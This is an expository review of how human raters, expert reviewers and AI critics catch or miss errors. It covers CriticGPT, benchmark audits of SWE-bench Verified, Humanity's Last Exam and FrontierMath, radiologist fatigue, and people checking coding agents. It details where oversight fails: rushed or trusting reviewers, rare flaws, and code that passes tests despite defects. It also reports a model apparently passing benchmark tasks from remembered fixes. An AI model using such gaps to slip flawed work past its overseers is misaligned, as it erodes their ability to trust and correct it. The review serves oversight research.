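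In one example from the paper, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so a path into a different directory called "/safedir2" would also pass. A reviewer who tries one file inside the directory and another somewhere obviously different sees the right behavior both times. CriticGPT pointed out the weakness and suggested a safer function. Programmers with some knowledge of security would recognize the problem at once if they thought about directories with similar names.

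Some contractors received CriticGPT's review as a draft they could edit. Their reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. The contractors often deleted the model's comments or left them unchanged, but less often added their own, so overall they did more to filter the model's claims than to find additional bugs.

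The filter was useful because model critics report bugs that do not exist. CriticGPT did this less than ChatGPT, but both flagged nonexistent and trivial problems far more often than people did. The human-machine teams fell in between. A contractor who accepts a nonexistent bug would give a sound program a lower score, so false alarms offset part of the gain in caught bugs.

A review with ten complaints is more likely to include the real bug than a review with two, and also more likely to include a false complaint. McAleese and colleagues could adjust CriticGPT to write longer or shorter reviews, but they did not know which length would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to train a separate model on the ratings collected at each setting, which was too expensive.

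### Planted bugs and natural ones

How people compare with AI critics depends on where the bugs came from. For the planted set, contractors added subtle mistakes to ChatGPT's programs. They had access to an AI critic and were supposed to confirm that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural set came from ordinary training data and included only programs that a rater had already given a low score and described as having a clear fault.

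Contractors who did not know the source of the reviews preferred the models' reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for natural bugs. CriticGPT had an advantage on the planted set because most of its training examples also contained planted bugs. The natural set favored human reviewers, since a person had already caught each bug in it. McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs were generally harder for people to find and more severe.

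People inserted the planted bugs, and a rater had already caught the natural ones. Neither set therefore represents the errors that worry developers most, which are mistakes that the model makes by itself and that raters usually approve.

Comparing two reviewers' findings can still underestimate how many bugs they missed. Suppose each finds 20 bugs in a collection of programs, and 16 of these are the same. The capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total as 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The reviewers have found 24 different bugs, which suggests that only about one remains. But if the programs contain another 20 bugs of a kind that neither reviewer looks for, the estimate is still 25.

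McAleese and colleagues looked more directly for overlooked errors by running CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the criticism. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

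The two percentages are not directly comparable. The 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, which were presumably worse than average. Some contractors may also have deferred to a persuasive criticism. But the check found hundreds of errors in answers that had been rated perfect.

The medical trials also use errors that people planted in the recommendations, and these may be easier or harder to spot than errors the model would make. The successor trial's three rating models may also detect planted errors more easily, because these are less likely to match their own mistakes. Testing the traffic light on natural errors would show whether it still works when the models make the same mistake.

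### What critics have caught since

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark from researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, tests how well newer language models find cultural and linguistic errors in text. Its 1,050 model-written responses include stories, creative ideas and everyday advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two language models searched each response for errors. An error found by one native speaker was included only if the other confirmed it, and an error found by a model was included only if both speakers confirmed it.

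Outsiders miss many of these errors. One story, for instance, used the scent of jasmine as a pleasant feature of an Indonesian city, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals. Catching such errors takes knowledge that comes from living in a place, and the domain experts are native speakers.

The native speakers found an average of 2.26 errors per response, while the finished collection contains about 7.1. Even if 2.26 is the average per person and the two people never marked the same error, the models contributed more than a third of the errors. So people missed many errors in their own language and culture that they accepted as real once a model pointed them out. They may have accepted some of these out of deference to the model, since each claim came with an explanation.

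The models had gaps of their own. None of those tested found more than 48% of the errors that people had identified. The best overall result on the full collection was an F1 score of 0.51, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged passages that really are errors, with recall, the share of errors that the checker flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A checker gets a high score only if its precision and recall are both high. Gemini 3.1 Pro's precision was 0.46 and its recall 0.55, even though a closely related model had helped to build the collection. Among the six best models, recall ranged from 36% to 72% for straightforward language mistakes, but only from 19% to 31% for cultural context that the response left out.

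The researchers also gave one model, Gemma 4 31B, a list of error types with definitions and examples. Its recall rose from 34% to 39%, but its precision fell from 60% to 52%. CriticGPT's longer reviews likewise caught more errors but raised more false alarms.

When the examples covered only the more obvious types of error, recall fell for four of the five subtler types. The declines were small, and a language model's response to examples is weak evidence of how people would react. But human raters given a checklist might also look less carefully for errors that are not on it.

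### Why six minutes were enough for ReaLMistake

Kamoi and colleagues' annotators did much better than the scientists, doctors and programmers, and took less time than any of them, at about six minutes per response. They worked on ReaLMistake, the benchmark of natural errors by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. When the team tested experts against the finished labels, the experts' average F1 score was 95.7 out of 100.

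The three tasks explain much of this. In the first, a model had to write and solve a math problem that met two to four explicit requirements, such as including a certain number. In the second, it had to check whether a short piece of evidence supported each part of a claim. In the third, it had to decide whether a mistake made a factual question unanswerable.

Kamoi and colleagues chose these tasks because people could judge them by objective standards. The math was high-school level, and the facts came from Wikipedia. The inputs were at most a few hundred words long, so an annotator could read everything in a minute or two and spend the remaining time checking. The annotators had also practiced on sample cases.

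Annotators in each task also knew where to look. They could check a math problem against its requirements one at a time, or compare each part of a claim with the evidence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues' experts had no such guide until their second reading. An answer about a paper can leave out an important experiment without any sign of the gap, whereas an annotator who has just read that a math problem must include a certain number can check for it.

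The annotators only had to decide whether a response contained any error, so finding one was enough for the right verdict, even if there were several. A reviewer who has to list every bug must keep looking after finding the first.

Errors were also common, appearing in about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's, so annotators had good reason to expect them. These high error rates also inflate F1 scores. Someone who flagged every response without reading it would score about 83, because recall would be perfect and precision would equal the share of flawed responses. The experts' F1 of 95.7 is still much better, particularly since 95% to 100% of their flags were correct in each test.

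The task was not easy for 2024 models under the same conditions. Two versions of GPT-4 flagged only 7% and 12% of GPT-4's flawed fact checks, although at least 95% of their flags were correct. CriticGPT, by contrast, caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist.

### Expertise without a reason to look

A rater has to do two things to catch an error. They have to examine the relevant part of the output, and they have to recognize that it is wrong. The chance of success is

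P(catch) = P(examine) × P(recognize, if examined)

Expertise mostly makes raters more likely to recognize an error in a claim they examine. It can also make them examine a claim without deciding to, because a false statement about a familiar experiment contradicts what they remember. Scientists don't usually remember the identification numbers of cited articles, so a false number doesn't draw their attention in this way.

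In a hypothetical example, raters check answers that contain 100 substantive errors and 100 fabricated references. Specialists and careful non-specialists both examine 90% of the claims with substantive errors, but specialists recognize 90% of the errors they examine and non-specialists only 30%. Both groups look up only 10% of the references, or 90% if they have a checklist, and they recognize every fabricated reference they look up.

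| Rater | Errors of substance caught | Invented references caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialist | 27 | 10 | 37 |
| Non-specialist with checklist | 27 | 90 | 117 |
| Specialist | 81 | 10 | 91 |
| Specialist with checklist | 81 | 90 | 171 |

On this mix of errors, a non-specialist with a checklist catches more than a specialist without one. But the non-specialist still misses the same 73 substantive errors with the checklist, and those may be more serious, since a physician would rather have a faulty reference than a wrong dose.

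In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' first round, raters with different training noticed partly different errors. The two scientists and a specialist in language models independently described the errors in the same answers. Of their 49 types of comment, 20 came from both sides, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the model specialist, who concentrated on matters such as how the model extracted information. For one answer about testing a set of microphones, the model specialist noted that crucial information was missing, and the scientist identified it as the main early test, which was the source of most of the lessons for improving the equipment.

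A list, however, covers only errors that someone has already noticed. When the ten experts read without it, they named three kinds of hallucination that it did not yet include: invented equations, false technical properties and false claims about science beyond the paper. Two or three experts named each kind. Raters who start with the list might not look for such errors, which is a reason to have them read without it first, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues did, and use it second.

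## Benchmark questions that passed expert review and were later found faulty

Experts also vet benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. They review questions and answer keys written by people rather than model outputs, but their task is similar to a rater's because they read each item and decide whether it is sound. Experts approved the items in the three benchmarks below, and later audits counted faults among them. Nobody planted these faults, so the objection that artificial errors are unlike real ones does not apply.

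A faulty item typically has a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question, or tests that reject correct work. In each case, a model can answer correctly and still be marked wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) measures whether a model can repair real software. Each problem pairs a fault report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the tests that came with the project's own fix. The model receives the report and the code but not the tests, and its fix must pass all of them. Because the tests accompanied one particular fix, a different fix that works equally well may fail them.

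OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company tried to remove faulty problems. It hired 93 developers experienced in Python, who first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labeled carefully. The developers did not necessarily know the projects beforehand, but they had time to familiarize themselves with each one. Each of 1,699 problems went to three developers, who separately rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: whether the description was too vague to be fair, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any problem that received a 2 or 3 from even one developer.

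OpenAI expected this rule to discard some sound problems and accepted that loss. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. The best score by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best published score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or flawed problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw an engineer reported. The audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

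In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three faults, and models often repaired the one described and failed on the other two. Another 5.1% of the problems had miscellaneous flaws.

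The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a model often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so flawed problems are overrepresented in the sample. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16.4% of the set. The true share is probably higher, because an audit of failures is likely to miss flawed problems that models pass. A model may pass an unfair test because it remembers the original fix, or pass with a wrong solution because the test is too lenient.

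Neither percentage is a miss rate, because calculating one also requires the number of flawed problems that the first reviewers removed. They discarded about 1,160 problems. If all of those were flawed, the 82 that got through are about 7% of all the flawed problems, and if only half were, they are about 12%. Both figures would rise if there were more flawed problems among those not audited. So the screening may have caught most of the flawed problems and still left a benchmark in which at least one problem in six was flawed, because the original collection contained so many.

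Unfair tests also give models that have seen the answer an advantage over models that merely solve the problem as described. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced this parameter.

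OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The estimate came from an audit that combined automated screening with human review.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Experts around the world wrote the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which cover dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organizers did not require them to fully verify its accuracy.

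Researchers at FutureHouse audited 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with the help of independent experts and one of the company's AI systems for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

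A conflict with the literature is strong evidence of an error, though published papers can be wrong. The audit covered only about an eighth of the benchmark, in subjects where a literature search is especially useful. Wrong answers in pure mathematics might be rarer or just harder to find.

The maintainers, who include the data company Scale AI, responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with the official answer to 18% of the questions in a health-focused subset. When a single expert's objection was enough to count a question as faulty, the figure rose to 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's. A large part of the dispute may therefore be about how many experts must object. OpenAI's 2024 screening used the stricter rule and removed an item after one objection.

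Ríos traces the errors to the organizers' selection of questions that the frontier models of the time failed. A question with a wrong official answer easily passes this filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the organizers discard every question for which a model gives the official answer. If models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. All 50 faulty questions also remain if no model gives any of the wrong official answers. The filter has then raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21% before any reviewer sees them. The effect grows as models improve. If they could answer 95% of the sound questions, only about 48 of those would remain, and more than half of all remaining questions would be faulty.

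Difficult benchmarks therefore need more careful review than easy ones, while their questions also take longer to check.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organization, developed it with more than 60 mathematicians. The paper *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a more demanding review than that of Humanity's Last Exam. Expert mathematicians verified that each problem was correct, looked for ambiguities and assessed its difficulty. They also checked that nobody could easily guess the answer without doing the mathematics.

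To estimate how many errors remained, FrontierMath's organizers had a random sample of problems reviewed again. About one in 20 needed correction, which Besiroglu and colleagues compared to the error rates of other major benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gives the original estimate as 7%. By then Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and used 10% as a conservative figure.

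Some errors came to light because models gave correct answers that the benchmark counted as wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of the hardest problems while evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grading program, and five versions of OpenAI's models had solved it without receiving credit. The other problem had faulty wording. Epoch also corrected the wording of a public sample problem after several models had correctly answered it as written.

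These cases suggest an easy way to look for errors. FrontierMath's answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, designed so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. If several models independently reach the same answer and it differs from the official one, either the models share a mistake or the official answer is wrong, and an expert can check which.

Epoch AI announced on May 11, 2026, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that its AI-assisted review of the whole benchmark had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but wanted people to check them before it published new scores.

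The corrected version followed on June 12. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records:

| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest problems | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". On the corrected problems, models ranked in a similar order but all scored higher. Errors that lower every model's score by about the same amount leave the ranking intact, much as overlooked translation errors did in the comparisons of translation systems, but they still make the models look less capable than they are.

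The second review in 2024 greatly underestimated the share of faulty problems. If 42% of the problems in its sample were faulty, reviewers who found errors in 5% caught about one faulty problem in eight, or one in six using the 7% estimate. This calculation is rough, because the benchmark grew after 2024 and Epoch may have counted smaller errors in 2026. But a second review can measure only the errors its reviewers can find, and they may miss the same kinds of errors as the first reviewers.

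### Too little time or the wrong instruction

The three reviews asked different things of their reviewers:

| Benchmark | Reviewers | Time per item | What they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Three developers per problem | Not stated | Clear description, tests that accept valid solutions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Experts in the subject | A few minutes | No full check of accuracy required |
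| FrontierMath | Mathematicians, with a second review of a sample | Not stated | Correctness, ambiguity, difficulty, resistance to guessing |

Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest case in which the review instructions were at fault. A reviewer could follow them and still approve a question with a wrong answer. More time would have helped only reviewers who chose to do more than the instructions required. New instructions without more time would not have been enough either, since the organizers can hardly have expected a full check within a few minutes. The maintainers' later review shows that experts can find many of the errors when they judge the answers themselves.

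OpenAI asked the developers reviewing SWE-bench Verified whether the tests would reject valid solutions, and the audit later found tests that did, so the instruction cannot explain why these tests passed review. Lack of time is also a doubtful explanation for a case like `get_annotation`. The tests import the function by name, and a developer who suspects a problem can search the description for that name in seconds. But to suspect one, the developer has to imagine a solution that uses a different name.

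The auditors had reason to suspect flaws because a strong model had repeatedly failed every problem they examined. At least six auditors also reviewed each problem. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of spotting a given flaw, three reviewers will catch it 66% of the time and six will catch it 88% of the time. The larger number of reviewers alone could therefore account for many of the newly found flaws. A second team rechecked each reported flaw, which limited the false alarms that more reviewers would otherwise produce.

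FrontierMath's reviewers were told to verify correctness, so a shortage of time is a more plausible explanation there. Solving a problem independently can take days, while reading the author's solution is much quicker but may let a reviewer miss a small mistake. The share of problems with errors was slightly lower in Tier 4, the hardest tier, although with only 50 problems the difference could easily be chance. If time were the only cause, that share should have been the highest, unless reviewers also spent longer on those problems.

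It might be better to instruct reviewers to answer each question before seeing the official answer, as GPQA's expert validators did. A reviewer who gets a different answer then has a specific reason to investigate. Answering first also prevents the author's reasoning from shaping the reviewer's first judgment. Recchia and colleagues' participants faced that danger when they read GPT-4's explanations. But reviewers then need enough time to solve each question. Organizers who ask for independent solutions to FrontierMath's problems have to pay each reviewer for hours or days of work per problem.

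## Reviewers with fewer hours, long sessions and rare flaws

None of the benchmark reviews compared reviewers with more time to those with less, so they cannot show how many more faults reviewers would have caught with extra hours. Most of the causal evidence on hours and fatigue comes from older professions, such as patent examination and radiology.

### Patent examiners after a promotion

The US Patent Office allots its examiners hours per application based on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade 7 gets 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 gets 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest, they get 19.7 and 10.2. Each promotion cuts the hours by roughly 10 to 15%.

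In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these cuts to study what experts do with less time. Their data covered more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades rather than comparing senior examiners with junior ones, because people who earn promotions may differ in ability from those who don't.

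Supervisors assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so promoted examiners probably did not receive better ones. As a check, the researchers looked at whether the applicant had already filed in Europe or Japan and whether the applicant was a large organization. Examiners cannot influence either, and neither changed much with promotion.

Examiners gain experience as they are promoted, but they spend different numbers of years at each grade, which made it possible to estimate the effects of experience and grade separately. Within a grade, the share of applications an examiner granted eventually fell over the years, then jumped at the next promotion. Examiners also get raises within a grade that leave their hours unchanged, so higher pay is unlikely to explain the jumps.

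These are the changes between grade 7 and grade 14, after adjusting for years of experience:

| Measure | Average in the data | Change by grade 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +10.3 points |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45.4% | −4.6 points |
| Share of cited earlier work supplied by the examiner | 54.6% | −2.0 points |
| US patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan | 44.2% | −7.0 points |

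Without the separate adjustment for experience, the rise in grants is 18.6 points. Examiners with fewer hours cut back most on checking whether an invention is obvious, which takes the most time. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents rather than find a single one that already describes it.

The last row is the closest thing to a gold label, because the European and Japanese offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Suppose an examiner grants 60 of 100 applications before the cut in hours and 70 after it, and half of the first 60 also succeed at both foreign offices. If that share then falls by seven points to 43%, about 30 of the 70 succeed at both, the same number as before. On these figures, hardly any of the ten extra patents would have passed the more thorough review. The calculation is rough, since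 the seven-point fall has a wide margin of error and covers only inventions whose owners applied in all three places.

Another possible explanation is that examiners made less effort because the last two promotions also let them sign off on more of their own decisions. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which did not formally reduce supervision. They add that obviousness rejections fell the most, although an examiner who was making less effort might also drop the most laborious work first. The fall in grants within each grade is harder to explain this way, because supervisors would have had to relax suddenly at each promotion and then slowly become strict again.

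Running out of time leads patent examiners to approve applications because the law requires them to grant any application they can't state a reason to refuse. Many raters are in the same position, for instance when they must describe an error before they can lower a score. But a rater who has to find support for each claim may reject the item instead, as crowdworkers did when they flagged sound hotel advertisements. In the theoretical paper *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) extends the patent result to human review of AI output and argues that reviewers with less time per item become more lenient and less reliable. Less time probably makes raters less reliable in most rating jobs, but more lenient only where approval is the default.

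### Reading faster and reading tired

Radiologists spend seconds or minutes on each item, which is closer to the time raters spend. According to *Computed tomographic colonography*, they can read simple examinations such as ordinary X-rays quickly with little loss of accuracy, but reading complex scans faster usually makes them less accurate. In a small experiment with abdominal CT scans, five radiologists each read 12 scans at their normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made six major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

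Experienced readers can see a lot at a glance. *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology* (2022) describes research in which radiologists performed above chance when each section of a scan appeared for as little as 48 milliseconds. But subtle abnormalities take longer to find, and the same is probably true of subtle errors in model outputs.

A small retrospective comparison is only weak evidence that speed is harmless, though it seems to contradict the speed experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT examinations with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on comparison scans, and that times for X-rays were also similar. The evidence is weak because radiologists can slow down for difficult scans, which they are also more likely to get wrong. An experiment that sets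 the speed avoids this problem.

Fatigue has the same effect. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study in which Krupinski and colleagues had 20 radiologists and 20 trainees look for fractures in 60 bone examinations, once before a day's clinical work and once after it. Accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, measured as the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen case with a fracture more suspicious than one without. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, this corresponds to a fall in sensitivity (d′) from about 1.70 to 1.48. A change of threshold alone would not produce this drop, so tired readers had become worse at telling the cases apart.

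*Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that trainees' detection of fractures fell more than qualified radiologists' did. If the same is true of raters, long sessions would widen the gap between novices and experts. The review also mentions older studies with conflicting results on whether radiologists miss more at the end of the day.

The time of day may matter less when the workload is lighter. At the hospital studied in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, seniors corrected a slightly smaller share of emergency reports at night than during the day, though the difference was not significant. Night staff handled about 20 reports an hour and day staff about 26, and the hospital required rest before and after night shifts. The data came from ordinary working records, so the effect of the hour can't be separated from the effects of workload and rest.

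### What it means when raters speed up

The largest study of long sessions found no fall in detection. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the decisions of 360 specialists who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The specialists chose their own pace and breaks. The table compares their performance at the start of a session with their performance on the 200th woman since a break of at least 20 minutes.

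| Measure | Start of session | 200th woman |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per woman | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |

The specialists found as many cancers late in a session as early on, so the women they stopped recalling were mostly healthy. The data fit a rise in the criterion (c) without a matching fall in d′, meaning that readers needed more evidence to recall a woman but could tell women with cancer from those without as well as before. Early in a session, they recalled many women with only slight signs, so a higher threshold removed false alarms without adding noticeable misses.

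Changes in the mix of cases within a batch did not cause this pattern. In part of the original trial, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, and both still sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on.

A higher threshold can reduce correct detections as well as false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which, over the first 100 cases of a session, correct recalls fell by 5% and unnecessary ones by 19%. That study did not count the cancers that readers missed and doctors found later.

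These results contradict many earlier studies, in which observers began to miss signals within about half an hour. In the classic experiments, people watched a clock hand for an occasional double jump that was over in a moment. Mammograms and model outputs stay on the screen until the reader decides, so the mammogram study is the better guide to raters who set their own pace. But its readers each examined at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and had a strong reason to want to find cancer. A crowdworker on an unfamiliar topic may have neither that experience nor that motivation.

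The translation raters in Kocmi and colleagues' study also got faster as they worked. Practice, fatigue and a changed threshold could each have this effect, and would lead to different results on flawed and sound items:

| Explanation | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | After a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Steady or higher | No fixed direction | Most of the gain in speed remains |
| Skimming because of fatigue | Lower | Higher if approval is the default | Speed falls and accuracy recovers |
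| A higher threshold for flagging | Steady | Higher | The threshold drops again |

The mammogram readers mostly fit the last row. After a break of 20 minutes or more, they slowed down and recalled more women, though not as many as at the start of the day. Fatigue does not always make people faster. According to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, readers in Krupinski and colleagues' study took longer over images late in the day and were slower to look directly at the fractures.

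To tell these explanations apart, a company could place outputs with known verdicts at random points in each session and calculate d′ and c for early and late items. It should also randomize session and break lengths, since raters who choose to continue may be the least tired. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%, the company would need to plant about 350 flawed outputs early in sessions and another 350 late.

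### When most outputs are sound

People also change their threshold for reporting flaws when flaws become rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one. *When Not to Operate on Acute Cases* applies this finding to emergency CT scans and attributes the effect to a loss of vigilance. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a later, more specific model from Wolfe and colleagues, in which searchers can recognize a target as well as before but demand more evidence and stop searching sooner.

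Signal detection theory shows why demanding more evidence can be reasonable. If p is the share of flawed outputs and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, a rater gets the most verdicts right by setting the criterion at

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

The following figures are an illustration with an invented rater whose sensitivity is always 2:

| Flawed outputs per 1,000 | Best criterion | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Flawed outputs approved |
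|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 79 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 9 |

As the model improves, it makes 50 times fewer errors, but the rater approves only about nine times fewer flawed outputs. Developers still have fewer hidden errors, but each remaining error is much more likely to earn a reward.

Real raters may shift less than this, especially if they care more about misses than about false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 10 flaws per 1,000 is back at zero. The mammogram readers recalled about 4% of women when only about 1% had cancer, so they seem to have weighed misses heavily.

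A rater who picks the better of two answers doesn't need a threshold for calling an answer flawed, so the part of the effect that comes from shifting that threshold should disappear. Raters would still search for less time, and one who expects both answers to be correct may choose on style without checking the facts. The remaining errors also tend to be subtler, which lowers d′ however carefully people search. For example, experts missed more of GPT-4's errors than Llama 2's.

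Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should search. The model assumes that someone checks a draft for a flaw that takes κ minutes to find on average, and that they want to minimize the total time lost to checking, repairs and missed flaws. If q is the share of flawed drafts, the best checking time is

κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (cost of a missed flaw − cost of a repair)

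Checking isn't worth the time when the error rate is below q†. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed flaw wastes 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The best checking time is then 12.3 minutes if 10% of drafts are flawed, 4.3 minutes if 2% are and less than a minute if 1% are. In all three cases, about 8.5 flawed drafts per 1,000 get through. The miss rate therefore rises from 8% to 42% to 85% as the model improves, even though the checker spends the best amount of time in each case.

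Reviewers do worse if they trust the model too much. If 10% of drafts are flawed but reviewers believe that 1% are, they spend less than a minute on each draft and miss about 85 flawed drafts per 1,000 reviewed instead of 8.5. Lijo tested this prediction with language models as the reviewers, so the result is not direct evidence about people. The models compared nine figures in each AI-written brief with company filings. When told that the drafting model made errors one-tenth as often as it did, they checked seven fewer figures per brief. They missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true error rate.

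Human raters can come to overestimate a model's reliability without anyone misleading them. Naito points out that an institution learns only of the errors its reviewers detect. A rater who catches 40% of the flaws and gets no other feedback will think the model errs only 40% as often as it does. If they then check less, they will catch fewer flaws and trust the model even more.

Airports add simulated threats to the X-ray images of real bags, and *When Not to Operate on Acute Cases* suggests that radiologists practice on selected cases. A company could likewise add outputs with known flaws to its raters' work. This would make flaws more common and show raters what they had missed, but raters would probably also reject more of the sound outputs. They could still miss many flaws. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover test in which airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock weapons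 and explosives.

### People who supervise coding agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who check the work of AI agents, which carry out whole tasks with little guidance. They first interviewed 12 students and professionals who regularly used AI. When short of time, participants put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had done it. One said that when very busy, they might not even notice they had stopped paying attention. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. A third became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

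Interviewees can describe only the lapses they remember, so the team also ran an experiment. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three, using an agent the researchers controlled. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed the supplied checks, and one that passed them despite a defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run their own tests and question the agent before moving on.

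Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the failed cases where they rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. This doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped in the other cases, because fixing a defect also takes time and the researchers did not assign anyone a time limit.

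In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only repeated the supplied example or asked the agent to check itself. One program ignored refunds that it was supposed to subtract from a customer's bill. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this defect, but a test with a canceled charge would not. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 of the 71 cases and recognized the defect in 30 of those, so they failed more often because they didn't test the right thing than because they misread the result.

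More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, as expected if the difficulty lies in choosing the right test. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three programs had done. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but they recognized the defect more often. Practice and feedback outweighed any fatigue. Their confidence hardly changed.

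The effect of seeing the agent fail may have been brief. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since only six people had the second sequence and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

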